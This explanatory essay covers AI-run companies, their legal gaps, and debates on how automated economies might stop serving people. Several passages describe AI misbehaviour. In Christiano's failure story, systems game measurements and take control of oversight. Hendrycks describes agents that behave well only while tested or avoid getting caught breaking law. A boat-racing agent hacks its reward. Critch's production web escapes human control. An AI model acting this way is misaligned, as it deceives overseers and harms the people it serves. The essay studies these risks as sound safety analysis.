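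To test Delaware's rules, LoPucki formed a corporation there called BA 230. Under its founding document, the corporation had no board of directors and was managed by an LLC. Delaware accepted the document and later an annual report that named no director, and it still listed the company as in good standing in August 2017. A court might still have objected to the arrangement if someone had challenged it.

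Governments can still regulate what companies do despite the competition for registrations. The state where the dye works operates can punish an illegal discharge no matter where the company is registered. That state will find it harder to learn who, or what, controls the company. LoPucki cites a study in which researchers sent 7,462 requests for anonymous companies to 3,773 firms that set up companies for clients, in 181 countries. Almost half of the firms did not ask for proper identification, and 22% asked for no identity documents at all.

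Governments have since done more about this secrecy than LoPucki expected. He cited an estimate that a US bill to reveal companies' real owners had a 1% chance of passing, but Congress enacted a version of it, the Corporate Transparency Act, in 2021. Because it was a federal law, no state could attract business by offering an exemption. In March 2025, however, the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States, so only certain foreign companies still had to report their owners. Britain, by contrast, began requiring company directors to verify their identities in November 2025.

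These reforms show that governments can act, though the American reversal supports LoPucki's view that resistance is strong. Identity checks also cannot show whether the person on the register has any real authority.

### Filling the gaps in an AI agent's instructions

Even if Ruth's company tried to do what she intended, her operating agreement would be an incomplete contract. In human companies, employees use their judgement to fill some of the gaps. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield add that judges can supply missing terms and that trading partners can punish bad conduct by ending the relationship.

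People sometimes leave gaps deliberately because they plan to renegotiate when they know more, or because they expect a judge with better information to settle any dispute. Renegotiation is difficult with Ruth's company because she has withdrawn and, if she used the version with 1,000 members, she designed its voting rules to prevent changes. Instructions she wrote in 2026 could still be in force in 2036. A judge could interpret them, but only if someone brought a case.

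Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield warn that an AI system can need outside control, as a human agent does, even though its designer chooses its goals. Once it starts running with the wrong goal, it pursues that goal while people pursue their own, even if each side makes things worse for the other. For example, OpenAI trained a system to play a boat-racing game by rewarding it for points, and it circled the same targets instead of finishing the race.

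As a remedy, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield favour AI that can consult outside sources of norms. Law is one such source, and Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues argue in *Law-Following AI* (2025) that agents in high-stakes settings should refuse to break the law even when the people they work for order them to. Earlier scholars had imagined translating a few laws into code, but language models can now read laws as written. O'Keefe and colleagues would therefore impose legal duties on the agents themselves.

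An agent that followed the law would treat the waste water from the dye works if the discharge was illegal, but could let it keep harming the fishing businesses if it was legal. Following the law therefore meets Friedman's condition that companies obey the law, but not his condition about ethical custom. Other people also need a way to know that a company uses such agents, and to find the right agent when something goes wrong.

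### Registering agents and making someone pay

Hadfield and Koh (2025) propose registering agents and giving them identities, as governments do with companies. *How to Count AIs* uses a story to show why this is difficult. A household asks an AI assistant to improve its internet connection, and the assistant makes 17 copies of itself and consults other companies' models. Three months later the FBI arrives because the household's network has been using a defence contractor's connection without permission. Several of the agents no longer exist, and none of the others accepts responsibility.

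The article's remedy is the A-corp, a company that would need identifiable human owners. Every official act, such as signing a contract or spending money, would need a digital certificate that identifies the company. The certificate would make the act traceable to the owners, and an act without one would not count as the company's. The article argues that few businesses would adopt this system voluntarily, so the law should require it.

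The article also predicts that A-corps will become stable organisations that respond to penalties. Agents need computing power and money to pursue their goals, and the A-corp would hold both. Its managers would therefore avoid sharing control with agents that might use those resources for something else. Companies with careless managers would tend to run out of money. This process favours companies with consistent goals, but those goals can still be harmful.

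Penalties work only if the company has enough to lose. Suppose treatment costs the dye works $100,000 a year and inspectors catch an illegal discharge in one year out of ten. The fine must then be more than $1 million to make treatment cheaper. A company with assets of $500,000 can lose no more than that, so its expected penalty is at most $50,000 a year, and discharging the waste is still profitable. Compulsory insurance could help, because an insurer would have a reason to charge more for a works that did not treat its water.

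The law could instead make a named person pay. Under the A-corp proposal, owners could be responsible for harm that they could reasonably have prevented. This becomes harder to prove as agents act more independently, because an owner who knows little about the company's daily decisions can prevent less. German law focuses on the choice of manager. LoPucki notes that shareholders there who knowingly or through gross negligence let an ineligible person manage a company must compensate the company for the resulting damage. A similar rule for AI would give owners a reason to check an agent before putting it in charge.

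### What the law allows now

Delaware requires company directors to be human, so AI systems cannot be directors there. British companies need at least one human director. LoPucki's corporation avoided the Delaware rule by having no directors, and a British company could appoint a person who leaves every decision to software.

Software cannot be a member of an LLC either, because a member must be a legal person, but another company can be a member, and software may control that company. Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024 passed laws that deny legal personhood to AI. These laws do not clearly prevent Bayern's method, because the legal person in his method is the company.

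If an AI-run company breaks a contract, the other side can sue the company. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which most US states have adopted, recognises contracts that automated systems make even if nobody reviews them. Scholz warns that the act was written for basic automation and applying it to every algorithm would create opportunities for fraud and market manipulation. She proposes borrowing from agency law, which governs when one person's acts bind another. Winning a lawsuit may not help an unpaid supplier, though, since an LLC's members do not normally have to pay its debts.

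Bayern notes that an LLC does not protect people from liability for their own wrongs. If Ruth had designed a dangerous delivery drone, she could be liable for negligence even after leaving the company. Bayern also cites the *Restatement of Agency*, an influential summary of US law, which treats a computer program as a tool of the person who uses it.

Courts and legislators have also rejected attempts to blame the software. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for wrong information from its chatbot, after the airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. Since January 2026, California has barred developers and users of AI from arguing in their defence that the AI caused harm autonomously. New European Union rules will make manufacturers liable for defective software sold after 9 December 2026, even if they were not negligent.

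Criminal law leaves a larger gap, because many crimes require intent. If Ruth tells her program to maximise profit and then leaves, prosecutors may be unable to prove that she intended any crime it later commits. LoPucki thinks they might have to settle for a lesser charge of reckless conduct. Price-fixing raises a similar difficulty, since competition law usually requires an agreement between sellers. The company could still be fined or closed, but a founder who had already taken her money out might lose nothing. A responsible person is easier to find in the businesses that agents run today, such as an experimental shop whose human founders formally employ the staff.

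## From 2016: stories of automated companies that stop serving people, and the objection to them

Bayern and LoPucki asked what a single company without people could do under existing law. From 2016, writers on AI risk asked what would happen if most companies had no people and traded mainly with each other. They answered with stories in which the economy usually grows fast while people get less and less out of it. Although a story can't show how likely its ending is, critics can ask whether each step follows from the one before.

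### The ascended economy

In *Ascended Economy?* (2016), the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander begins with an ordinary company that makes batteries for electric cars. The inventor believes in technology, the workers want to support their families, the chief executive wants a yacht, and the shareholders are saving for retirement. The parent who buys the car needs it to drive her child to football practice. The company exists to make a profit, but the profit serves what all these people want.

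Alexander then removes the people one by one. An algorithm designs the batteries, robots build them, and an AI system runs the company. Each change raises profits, so a board that serves its shareholders would approve it. Next, an automated investment fund buys the shares, and the company switches to batteries for trucks that carry raw materials between other automated companies. If this happened everywhere, the result would be what Alexander calls an ascended economy, which could keep opening mines and building factories without any person benefiting.

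In his simplest example, one company makes mining robots out of steel and another uses mining robots to produce steel. The two could trade with each other indefinitely without any other customers. If a robot produces 3 tonnes of steel before it wears out, and a new robot takes 2 tonnes to build, then 100 robots produce enough steel to build 150. After ten rounds there are more than 5,700 robots.

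Alexander raised the main objection to this himself. The first companies had to sell to people, because there were no other buyers, and later companies sold to those companies. A rich person could pay for a closed loop of steel and robots but would have no reason to. Similarly, if companies own each other, the chain of ownership should still end with human shareholders. In the steel example, each robot produces 1 tonne more than it takes to replace it, and that tonne belongs to somebody. Owners who wanted cars could take it as a dividend, so the loop keeps growing against their interests only if they can't claim the surplus.

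He therefore thought people would drop out of the economy only by accident, perhaps through long supply chains. Suppose there are a hundred companies between a mine and a household, and each gives its customer 99% of what that customer wants. If the errors accumulate, the household gets only about 37% of what it wants. But customers also correct errors, since a mine that offers ore the smelter can't use will lose the sale.

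Alexander was more worried about harm to people outside the company. Governments could give every citizen shares in the automated economy, which he thought would be very good for a while. But the companies would have no scruples except those developers had programmed into them. A company that had to make money and obey a Brazilian law against clearing the rainforest would have a reason to look for loopholes, and a more capable company would find more of them. Regulating companies would then require solving the alignment problem, which is how to get AI systems to pursue the goals people intend.

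He did not expect this future, because he thought superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than any person, would probably appear in a laboratory before automated companies had time to fill an economy.

### Corporations as slow AI

In December 2017 two science fiction writers argued that something similar had already happened with human companies. In *Dude, you broke the Future!*, a talk at a hackers' congress in Leipzig, Charles Stross called corporations "very old, very slow AI's". A company's stated goal may be to make cars or sell insurance, but it must also bring in revenue, or it will go bust or a bigger company will buy it. It usually earns that revenue by selling its product, but sometimes it changes the rules instead, as when carmakers lobby for laws that favour cars over trams and buses. Stross added that a company keeps each employee only as long as that person does the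 job more efficiently than software.

Ted Chiang's *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* responded to Elon Musk's example of an AI system that is told to pick strawberries and covers the planet in strawberry fields. Chiang found it odd that a machine clever enough to do this would never consider whether it was a good idea. Then he realised that companies already behave this way. He conceded that companies do not run themselves and that the people in charge can reflect on what they are doing, but argued that markets don't reward them for it.

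Chiang concluded that the fear of superintelligent AI reflects the habits of Silicon Valley, not a real threat. Alexander replied in *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018). He accepted the comparison, since the people at Facebook know that friendships away from the screen matter, but the company has little incentive to act on that knowledge. A future AI system could also understand human values without pursuing them. But he saw no reason to conclude from the resemblance that such a system would be harmless or would never exist, just as the resemblance between fusion power stations and stars does not make the power stations impossible.

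Another reply is that companies are limited by the people in them. Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences* points out that a company greatly outperforms an individual at work it can divide among many employees, but is at or near the human level at other tasks. Chess, for example, is hard to divide, and in 1999 Garry Kasparov won a game against thousands of people who voted on each move. The limit is not absolute. AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* notes that groups often do better than individuals of similar average ability.

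People also limit what a company will try to do. *The UFAI among us* (UFAI means "unfriendly AI") describes corporations as AI systems built out of people, but says that nobody can change those people's values arbitrarily. The manager of a chemical plant has to breathe the local air, and an engineer who dislikes what the plant does can resign or talk to a journalist.

These limits help explain why companies have done less damage than the comparison with a runaway AI system might suggest. They are less reassuring about fully automated companies, which have no employees to slow them down or object.

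### The production web

In 2021 the AI researcher Andrew Critch described in more detail how an economy might reach this point. His essay, *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, is about disasters that involve many powerful actors, with no single person or AI system responsible. Its main example is the production web, a network of automated companies that trade with one another and need no outside input.

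The story begins with software that helps managers by analysing a company's cash flow, work and internal messages and recommending more profitable decisions. Managers find that it can direct their staff without them and even settle some disputes. Companies that don't use it fall behind, so it spreads through nearly every industry and replaces managers at various levels, sometimes including the chief executive.

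The most automated companies also negotiate faster, and they begin to trade heavily with each other. Some supply materials, property, construction and power, while others use robots to build almost anything. Together they can operate without buying from anyone else. One of them develops software that can do engineering, including improving the management software. Within a few years, most of the companies have replaced all their human workers, who receive generous retirement packages.

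At this stage people are doing well, because the companies sell them plenty of goods very cheaply. But each company now maximises production in its industry, or something close to it. Its exact goals are hidden in the parameters of AI systems that developers trained on what worked in the early days of the software. The companies switch to digital currencies because banks are too slow, which leaves regulators without a paper trail. Board members can no longer tell whether the companies are "serving or merely appeasing humanity".

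US competition law offers little help because its consumer welfare standard makes it hard to bring a case against companies that supply cheap goods. Chiang had complained that Google, Facebook and Amazon escaped scrutiny for the same reason. By the time everyone agrees that the companies' goals are incompatible with human survival, people depend on the companies for basic needs, and the companies' facilities are well defended. The companies no longer have to please anyone to keep producing. They gradually use up or destroy things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen, until nobody can survive.

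### Why the order of events may not matter

Critch retold the story with some steps changed. In the second version, software replaces engineers before managers. Coding tools spread first, companies use them to build software that negotiates deals, and one company later develops an automated manager.

In the third version, banks and regulators do more to keep up. Some banks automate themselves and handle the companies' payments, and governments demand regular reports on what the companies spend and how it benefits society. But some countries ask for less to attract business, and their economies boom. Stricter countries then relax their rules or lose influence. When people ask governments to shut the companies down, governments find they could do so only by fighting a civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them.

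He also wrote a much faster version, in which the companies are decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), which run on software and digital contracts. Within five months they have deals with almost every major company. They give away houses and food, and most people are delighted. In the second year some of them start covering the land with factories that build more factories.

Critch uses these versions to illustrate what he calls a robust agent-agnostic process, which involves many agents and tends to play out the same way no matter which of them carries out which step. A group walking to a restaurant is an example. It is robust because a person who stops to look in a shop window will hurry to catch up. It is agent-agnostic because anyone might be at the front, and whoever is there will tend to choose the route. Critch adds that it can be easier to persuade the whole group to go somewhere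 else than to persuade one member to stay behind.

Critch argues that competitive pressure keeps the production web moving in the same direction, whether managers or engineers lose their jobs first, and whether banks automate or lose their business to automated rivals. In each case faster ways of producing replace slower ones, and people are slower than machines. Making one company safe would therefore not be enough, because another would take its place. Critch wants developers to build AI systems that care about human survival, and he wants governments and companies to reduce the competitive pressure. He doesn't think every process of this kind is bad, and he supports a proposal for companies to compete at providing good regulation.

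Critch gave every version the same ending, so the versions alone do not show that the ending is hard to avoid. The case for his conclusion rests on the pressure they share. That pressure explains well why companies would automate, because a company that pays more for the same work loses business. It explains less well why automated companies would stop supplying people, since they grew by selling people cheap goods.

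### Christiano's objection

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, made a similar point in the essay's comments. He agreed that competition pushes companies to automate, to trade with whoever offers the best terms and to invest heavily. But he argued that a company aligned with its shareholders would also do these things, because they would make its shareholders richer. He asked at what point such a company would decide to use its resources against its shareholders' interests.

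His objection depends on the difference between how a company produces and what happens to the proceeds. Two automated shipping companies could have identical ships and costs, with one run for the benefit of pensioners and the other run only to own more ships. A customer choosing between them would see no difference. The second might grow faster because it never pays a dividend, but the first could also reinvest its profits for as long as the pensioners were willing to wait. Competition forces both to be efficient, but the first can still be run for the pensioners.

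Christiano asked the same question about later parts of the story. If board members could not tell whether their company was serving them, an aligned AI chief executive would explain the situation to them. It would want their help, because a disaster for them would be a failure by its own standards. Later in the story, farmland and oxygen are running out, but the companies can still get electricity and build factories. AI systems that cared about their owners would put just as much effort into keeping those owners alive.

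He saw two possible answers. The chief executives might by then have handed control to AI systems that did not share the owners' goals, in which case the underlying problem would be a failure to align individual systems. Or they might still want to benefit people but fear losing to rivals if they did. Critch would then have to explain what exactly they would be giving up, and why a company could not accumulate resources as fast as its rivals and let its owners decide how to use them.

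### Critch's reply

Critch answered that the trouble could start with the board. At first the directors meet the AI chief executive regularly and correct its course. The meetings slow the company down, so the directors tell the AI to act without them. It warns that its decisions will match their wishes less closely, and they tell it to go ahead anyway. On this account, the directors make the decision Christiano was looking for when they stop checking the AI's decisions. Every board would prefer that all boards kept meeting, but they fail to agree, and competition law may make agreement harder.

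Christiano doubted that such a chief executive was aligned to begin with. If an AI system does what its owners want only while they are checking, and knows that its other actions will lead to their deaths, it is a central example of the failure that alignment research is meant to prevent.

Critch then offered a story in which the AI does what its users want. Two cultures, A and B, both want to preserve human values. Within A, a subculture comes to care more about efficient business than about those values. The shift is too subtle to prompt the leaders of A and B to meet and regulate it. The subculture builds fully automated companies, which make A more productive, and A begins to dominate B. By then A's leaders have little power over the subculture, and B lets a similar one grow to keep up. The people who gain power are willing to risk human survival, and in the end they lose control as well.

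Christiano asked why the subculture would win against people who cared about human welfare and invested just as carefully. He suggested three possible advantages:

- It might use badly aligned AI to get ahead, but that would again be a failure of alignment.
- It might save more, because it spends less on people, but he thought this advantage was too small to matter.
- Its members might cooperate better because they all want the same thing, an idea he credited to another writer on AI risk, Wei Dai.

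Critch thought the third was probably the best way to put his concern. He argued that the parts of each culture that aim only at production would find it easy to make deals with each other because their goal is simple, while people would find it harder to agree on how to protect values that are difficult even to describe. Christiano replied that an American manufacturer that gave its methods away to Chinese rivals would do worse than one that charged for them, and its American owners would also want it to charge. Critch suggested that two monopolies might charge each other less if both gained from it. But companies that cared about their owners could make the same deal, so this does not explain why companies that are indifferent to people would do better.

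### Christiano's own failure story

In April 2021 Christiano published a story of his own, *Another (outer) alignment failure story*, in which people lose control of an automated economy even though they keep checking it. They train AI systems to run businesses by rewarding results they can measure. Sometimes the results look good but aren't. People notice, improve their measurements, and use more AI systems to check the first ones. This works for a while, but people understand less and less of what they oversee, and the training increasingly rewards systems for making the measurements look good. Eventually the systems take control of the measurements, and the records look fine while people lose control of what is happening.

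The two stories suggest different remedies. In Critch's story, regular board meetings could have kept the companies on course, but competition ends the meetings, so an agreement among boards might have prevented the disaster. In Christiano's, the checks continue and still fail, so the remedy is to build AI systems that don't try to deceive the people checking them. Competition still matters in his story because it gives people a reason to rely on systems they don't understand.

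### What each side has to assume

Critch and Christiano did not reach agreement. Their positions depend on different answers to three questions.

| Question | What Critch's story needs | What Christiano's objection needs |
|---|---|---|
| Does serving people cost output? | It costs enough for companies that do it to fall behind | It costs very little once people can align AI |
| Can owners or governments agree on limits? | They fail to agree in time | They agree once AI advisers warn them honestly |
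| Do harms fall outside the company? | They fall on people who cannot stop them | Owners or governments notice them and act |

To support his answer on cost, Christiano supposed that owners on average reinvest 99% of their income, while one owner reinvests 95% and spends the rest on living well. He estimated that her share of the economy would fall by about half by the time the economy was 10,000 times larger. If wealth grows at a rate proportional to the fraction reinvested, her share falls by only about a third, and she ends up almost 7,000 times richer than she was. Critch agreed that supporting people would be cheap in the long run, but he was thinking of an earlier period, when companies that ignored human values might quickly get ahead.

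Profit margins also affect whether a company can afford board meetings and safety checks. Suppose these cost $2 for every $100 of sales. A company that would otherwise make $10 on those sales still makes $8, so it can afford them and grows a little more slowly. If competition has already reduced its profit to $1, it loses $1, just as a dye works that only broke even lost money by treating its water. So strong competition keeps prices low for buyers but also leaves companies less money for anything buyers don't pay for.

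An agreement between companies would remove this difficulty, but it would be hard to keep. For example, two companies might each make $10 million if both keep their checks and $8 million if both drop them, after the cost of extra accidents. If only one drops them, it makes $12 million and the other makes $6 million. Each makes more by dropping its checks, whatever the other does, so both drop them and make $8 million. A government that required the checks would make both better off.

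The researcher Carl Shulman, also writing in the comments, thought governments would do this. The United States, its NATO allies, Japan and China together produce roughly two-fifths of the world's output and an even larger share of its AI and computing, and they already regulate companies for reasons much less serious than human extinction. Honest AI advisers would warn their governments of the danger, and a small number of governments should be able to reach an agreement. Critch was less confident. He thought there was at least a 10% chance that two or more cultures would gradually give up control until humanity died out this century. Shulman's argument works best if the warnings are clear, but the subculture Critch describes grows too slowly to attract attention.

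Harms outside the company are one possible answer to Christiano's original question. Suppose ten automated companies, each with different owners, draw water from the same underground source. Extra pumping earns a company $1 million a year and does $3 million of damage, spread evenly across all ten groups of owners. A company that serves its owners will pump, because they gain $1 million and bear only $300,000 of the damage. When all ten do this, each group gains $1 million and bears $3 million of damage, so all the owners are worse off even though each company acted in its owners' interest. But the owners then have a strong reason to agree on a limit, and companies aligned with them would help negotiate one. This answer therefore works only if the owners cannot agree, or if most of the damage falls on people who own nothing.

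Part of the dispute is over what "aligned" means. Critch treats it as a matter of degree and calls an AI chief executive highly aligned if the board is happy with its decisions, given what rivals are doing. He warns against treating an almost perfectly aligned system as perfect, since one that gets 9,999 decisions in 10,000 right will still get about 100 wrong in a million. Christiano would not call a system aligned if it knowingly acted against the people it served. His use of the word is right if an aligned company does what its owners want, including things they shouldn't have to spell out, such as their wish to stay alive.

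Choosing a definition does not settle what companies will do. Christiano himself expected many people to be reasonably happy with misaligned systems that performed well in audits, and he doubted that commercial pressure alone would make AI safe. His factual disagreements with Critch are about what better systems would cost, how likely people are to agree on limits, and how soon anyone would notice a problem. Because of these disagreements, Christiano favoured work on aligning individual systems, while Critch thought new researchers could do more good by studying how companies and countries with advanced AI might bargain with each other.

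### A future that keeps human boards

A later story, *A brief history of the automated corporation*, describes a less extreme outcome. It is told from 2041, after companies have gradually automated one task after another, then the management of those tasks. The first companies without human workers appear in 2032 and are mostly gimmicks. By 2041, AI systems essentially run most new companies, but all except two small countries still require human boards of directors.

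A legal requirement of this kind avoids the problem Critch's directors faced, because a company does not fall behind by having a human board if its rivals must have one too. The two countries without the rule could attract companies away from the others, although in the story fully autonomous companies remain a tiny fraction of the total. Many of the directors rely on AI for much or all of their work, so their authority may be only formal.

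Regulators in the story break up monopolies more readily than before, because splitting an automated company usually wastes less. Estonia experiments with automated regulators that can inspect companies more thoroughly. After a series of scandals in 2036, the United States and the European Union make AI suppliers liable when their services help a company break the law. The main suppliers then refuse such work, but small ones take it on and go bankrupt when their clients are caught.

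On average, the automated companies cause much less harm that leads to lawsuits than the human-run companies they replaced. Many people still believe the companies are damaging society but cannot agree on how. The court record does not show whether these people are right, because Critch's companies would also have faced few successful lawsuits while they were selling people cheap goods.

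## From 2023: competition as natural selection among automated companies

Critch and Christiano could not agree on why companies that ignored people should outgrow companies that cared about them. One possible answer is natural selection, which doesn't require anyone to want this outcome. If some kinds of company grow faster than others and pass on the traits that make them grow, they will come to fill the economy, even if their founders intended something else. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) made this argument about AI systems in general. It would explain how an economy could drift towards Critch's production web.

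### The conditions for selection

Natural selection can act on any population, with or without genes, that meets three conditions given by the biologist Richard Lewontin: its members differ, later members resemble earlier ones, and some kinds spread faster than others. Hendrycks expects AI systems to meet all three. Users will give their agents different goals and limits, developers will base new agents on old ones or imitate a rival's, and businesses will adopt some agents more widely than others. Selection could work quickly, because developers could replace AI systems many times a year, while a human generation takes decades.

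He then argues that the traits that spread will often be bad for people. One company might tell its agent never to break the law, while another tells its agent "don't get caught breaking the law". The second agent can also break the law when that pays, so it will usually earn more. An agent may also spread because it seems useful when it isn't, because switching it off would be inconvenient for its owner, or because it is good at acquiring resources. Testing would remove some of these agents, but an agent that recognised a test could behave well until the test ended, as Volkswagen's cars did in emissions tests.

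Hendrycks calls such traits selfish, meaning they help a system spread at people's expense, whether or not the system intends anything. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates his argument, gives the example of AI that helps people build more intelligent systems that are harder to understand. People lose some control even though the AI only did what they asked.

Cooperation also evolves in nature, but Hendrycks doubts that AI systems would cooperate with people. Animals and people often return favours, which makes sense only while each side has something to offer. People rarely cooperate with ravens, and he thinks far more capable AI systems would have as little reason to cooperate with us. They might cooperate with each other and leave people out. The argument is more convincing for people as workers than as customers or owners, who have money to offer even if they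 have no useful skills.

### Two kinds of company

Biologists describe selection with the replicator equation. If *x*ᵢ is the market share of companies of kind *i*, and *g*ᵢ is their growth rate, then

d*x*ᵢ/d*t* = *x*ᵢ(*g*ᵢ − *ḡ*),

where *ḡ* is the average growth rate, weighted by market share. A kind of company gains share if it grows faster than the average. The average itself rises as the fastest growers become a larger part of the market, so a company can keep growing at the same rate and lose share more and more surely.

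Suppose two kinds of company start with half the market each. For every $100 of capital, a company sells $100 of goods a year and makes a profit of $10. Careless companies reinvest all of the profit and grow 10% a year. Caring companies spend $2 of it on protecting people from harm, reinvest the other $8 and grow 8%. In the first year, the caring companies lose only about half a percentage point of the market. After 50 years, they have grown 47-fold and the careless ones 117-fold, which leaves the caring companies with 47/(47 + 117), or about 29% of the market.

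A small change in what customers pay can reverse this. If they pay caring companies 3% more, those companies earn an extra $3 and grow 11% a year. Fines can also reverse it. If inspectors catch one careless company in ten each year and fine it $30 for every $100 of capital, careless companies lose an average of $3 per $100 and grow 7% as a group.

| Case | Growth of caring companies | Growth of careless companies | Caring companies' share after 50 years |
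|---|---|---|---|
| No reward for care | 8% | 10% | 29% |
| Customers pay 3% more for care | 11% | 10% | 61% |
| Careless companies pay fines | 8% | 7% | 61% |
| Careless companies pass as caring and collect the 3% too | 11% | 13% | 29% |

In the last row, customers cannot tell the caring companies from the others, just as buyers in Akerlof's used-car market cannot tell good cars from bad ones, so the premium no longer helps the caring companies.

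### Customers, owners and law as part of the environment

The example also points to the main objection to Hendrycks. Selection favours whatever spreads in a particular environment, and customers, owners and governments are a large part of a company's environment. People bred dogs from wolves by keeping the animals they liked, and they could do something similar with companies by buying from the good ones and closing the bad ones.

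Hendrycks accepts part of this. He lists being useful to the user among the traits that help an AI system spread, and in his own example of selection outside biology, customers did the selecting. Microsoft made its browser, Internet Explorer, hard to remove from its computers, but people found it slow and unsafe and moved to Chrome. But customers select for what they notice and want at the time. Hendrycks gives the example of companies that copied TikTok's addictive short videos because people watched them. He also writes that global coordination could stop the competition, and he calls his story of how people lose control speculative.

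His comparison of the two agents has a similar gap. An agent willing to break the law has more options, but it earns more only if it escapes punishment and its trading partners don't mind. If a supplier can verify that an agent cannot cheat, it might prefer to deal with that agent and lend to it on better terms, which would make the agent's limit an advantage.

Owners are a less reliable influence than customers, because paying them slows growth. A company that pays $2 of its $10 profit as a dividend grows 8% a year, the same as one that spends the $2 on care. Unchecked selection therefore favours companies that pay their owners nothing. The owners of slower companies can still be rich, like Christiano's owner who spent more of her income, because a smaller share of a much larger economy can be worth a lot. Losing share harms them mainly if size brings power, for example if faster companies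 outbid everyone else for land and energy or have more influence over the law.

### Why selection among human companies is weak

In an essay that Dwarkesh quotes, the writer Gwern Branwen asked why a few excellent companies had not taken over every industry long ago, as they should have if selection worked well on human companies. In his view, human companies vary and face competition, but they cannot copy themselves, because they consist of people. Nobody can duplicate the staff of a successful company and put them to work in another industry. The company may not even stay the same over time, as employees leave and its culture changes. Gwern treats profit and loss, the outside measure that Dwarkesh also relies on, as a slow but unbiased backstop.

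Poor copying can almost cancel the effect of selection. Suppose caring companies grow 8% a year and careless ones grow 10%. Suppose also that one company in 20 switches kind each year, because a careless company hires a conscientious chief executive or a caring company's agents forget why it had a rule. The caring companies then never fall below about 46% of the market. If only one company in 1,000 switches each year, the caring companies' share eventually falls to about 5%, because accurate copying lets the same difference in growth accumulate.

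Dwarkesh expects automated companies to copy themselves very accurately. Such a company could copy one good engineer, or copy a whole team whose skills fit together and set it to work on 1,000 projects. It could merge what the copies learn by feeding their experience back into a central AI system, and distil that system into smaller versions specialised for particular jobs. A company that had learned to make batteries well could then reproduce its methods in another industry without hiring anyone. He expects selection among such companies to be much faster than it is among companies now, though his 25% confidence applies to this too.

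Accurate copying preserves a habit of treating customers well as faithfully as a habit of cheating them, so if caring companies have even a slight advantage, they spread as surely as careless ones would. Selection also needs variation, and if most companies used copies of the same few AI models, they might differ too little for selection to have much effect. Dwarkesh considers whether the first company to automate everything could absorb the rest of the economy, because its parts would communicate so easily. With only one company left, there would be no selection among companies, although the company might still give more money to its more successful departments.

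### Machines that make slightly too many copies

Ely and Szentes (2024), in *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, tested whether customers and owners could control selection through prices. In their model, mentioned earlier, mutant machines end human consumption even though people own the companies, buy the goods and can unplug any machine, since they decide how much electricity each one gets. A machine's AI decides only how to divide the machine's output between goods for people and new machines, which carry copies of the same AI. The efficient machine makes exactly one replacement for itself and uses the rest of its output for people, while a faulty one makes more machines and fewer goods.

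If buyers can read a machine's code, the market can keep faulty machines, which make too many copies of themselves, from spreading. The price of these machines can be zero, so a company that owns one earns nothing from the extra copies and gives it less electricity, and it then reproduces too slowly to spread. If buyers know nothing about the code, every machine has the same price and gets the same electricity, and the faulty ones take over.

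More surprisingly, faulty machines can spread even when buyers know almost everything. Ely and Szentes let buyers see how many copies a machine made, with a small random error. For example, the error might never exceed 0.1, with its probability falling in a straight line to zero at that limit. A reading above 1.1 copies then proves that a machine is faulty. A machine that makes 1.01 copies is detected this way 0.5% of the time. Even if buyers destroy all its copies whenever that happens, it leaves an average of 1.01 × 0.995, or about 1.005, copies in each generation. After 1,000 generations it has about 140 descendants. A machine that makes 1.02 copies is detected 2% of the time and slowly dies out.

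Buyers therefore catch large faults and miss small ones. Ely and Szentes proved that some small enough fault can always invade the efficient economy, however accurate the readings are, so the only stable outcome leaves people with nothing. Their model lets copying errors change the AI's aims, whereas Pinter's keeps the aims fixed and changes only the AI's effort.

The proof depends on Ely and Szentes's assumption that the probability of an error falls smoothly to zero as errors get larger. If every error up to 0.1 were equally likely, buyers would detect a machine making 1.01 copies 5% of the time, and they could stop it by destroying its copies. Ely and Szentes also assume that buyers judge each machine by a single reading. An inspector who averaged 10,000 readings from machines with the same origin would easily distinguish 1.01 copies from 1, although a smaller fault might still go undetected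 and spread more slowly. The result therefore concerns small faults that nobody looks for, and people could guard against them with better records as well as better prices.

### Agents that refuse to trade with selfish partners

*Interactive Alignment* (Chassang, 2026) describes an economy in which people have no control. AI agents run farms that grow either barley or hops, and a barley farm and a hops farm must trade to make beer. Each farm gives some of its beer to people and invests the rest in expansion. Giving beer away slows a farm's growth and brings it nothing in return, so generous farms fall behind selfish ones, as the caring companies did when nobody rewarded them. Chassang asks whether the farms could keep each other generous by refusing to trade with selfish partners. He assumes that every farm can see its partner's constitution, the written principles that guide the partner's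 agent.

He uses the replicator equation to show that simple generosity does not last, and neither does a rule to trade only with farms that give. A farm can drop the rule, keep giving, and lose nothing, because farms don't check whether their partners enforce it. Once enough farms have stopped enforcing the rule, selfish farms can spread. Adding a second rule, to trade only with farms that enforce the first, leaves the same problem, because a farm can drop the second rule instead.

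In this version of the model, the rule that works is to trade only with farms that give and that follow this same rule. A farm that drops any part of the rule loses its partners. If rule-following farms give away half their beer and selfish farms are 10% of the population, a rule-following farm trades 90% of the time and keeps half, so it invests 0.45 of a full harvest on average. A selfish farm keeps everything but trades only 10% of the time, so it invests 0.1. Selfish farms win once they exceed a third of the population.

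That threshold is a weakness if farms keep changing at random. A run of bad luck can carry the selfish farms past a third, while the generous farms need to reach two-thirds to recover. Chassang calculates that with *N* farms that give away a fraction *s* of their output, and with very rare changes in either direction, the rule-followers' long-run share of the population is

(1 − *s*)^(*N*−1) / [1 + (1 − *s*)^(*N*−1)].

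For only ten farms that give away half, this is about 0.2%.

His remedy is for generous farms to be pragmatic, giving beer to people and rejecting selfish partners only when generous farms are a large enough majority, and otherwise behaving like selfish farms. If they give up to half their beer, they should start giving only once they are at least two-thirds of the population. They then never grow more slowly than selfish farms, and when changes are very rare, every farm is generous at least half the time. But people get nothing from these farms whenever selfish farms are too common.

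Chassang also simulated the economy with a language model making the decisions. He ran ten simulations for each constitution, each lasting 100 rounds and starting with 100 farms that all had that constitution. In every round, new farms replaced 40 old ones and the agents revised their principles to become more productive. The pragmatic constitution was milder than in the theory because its farms still gave 30% of their beer when a partner did not promise to share.

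| Initial constitution | Beer given to people | Share of all beer | Successful trades |
|---|---|---|---|
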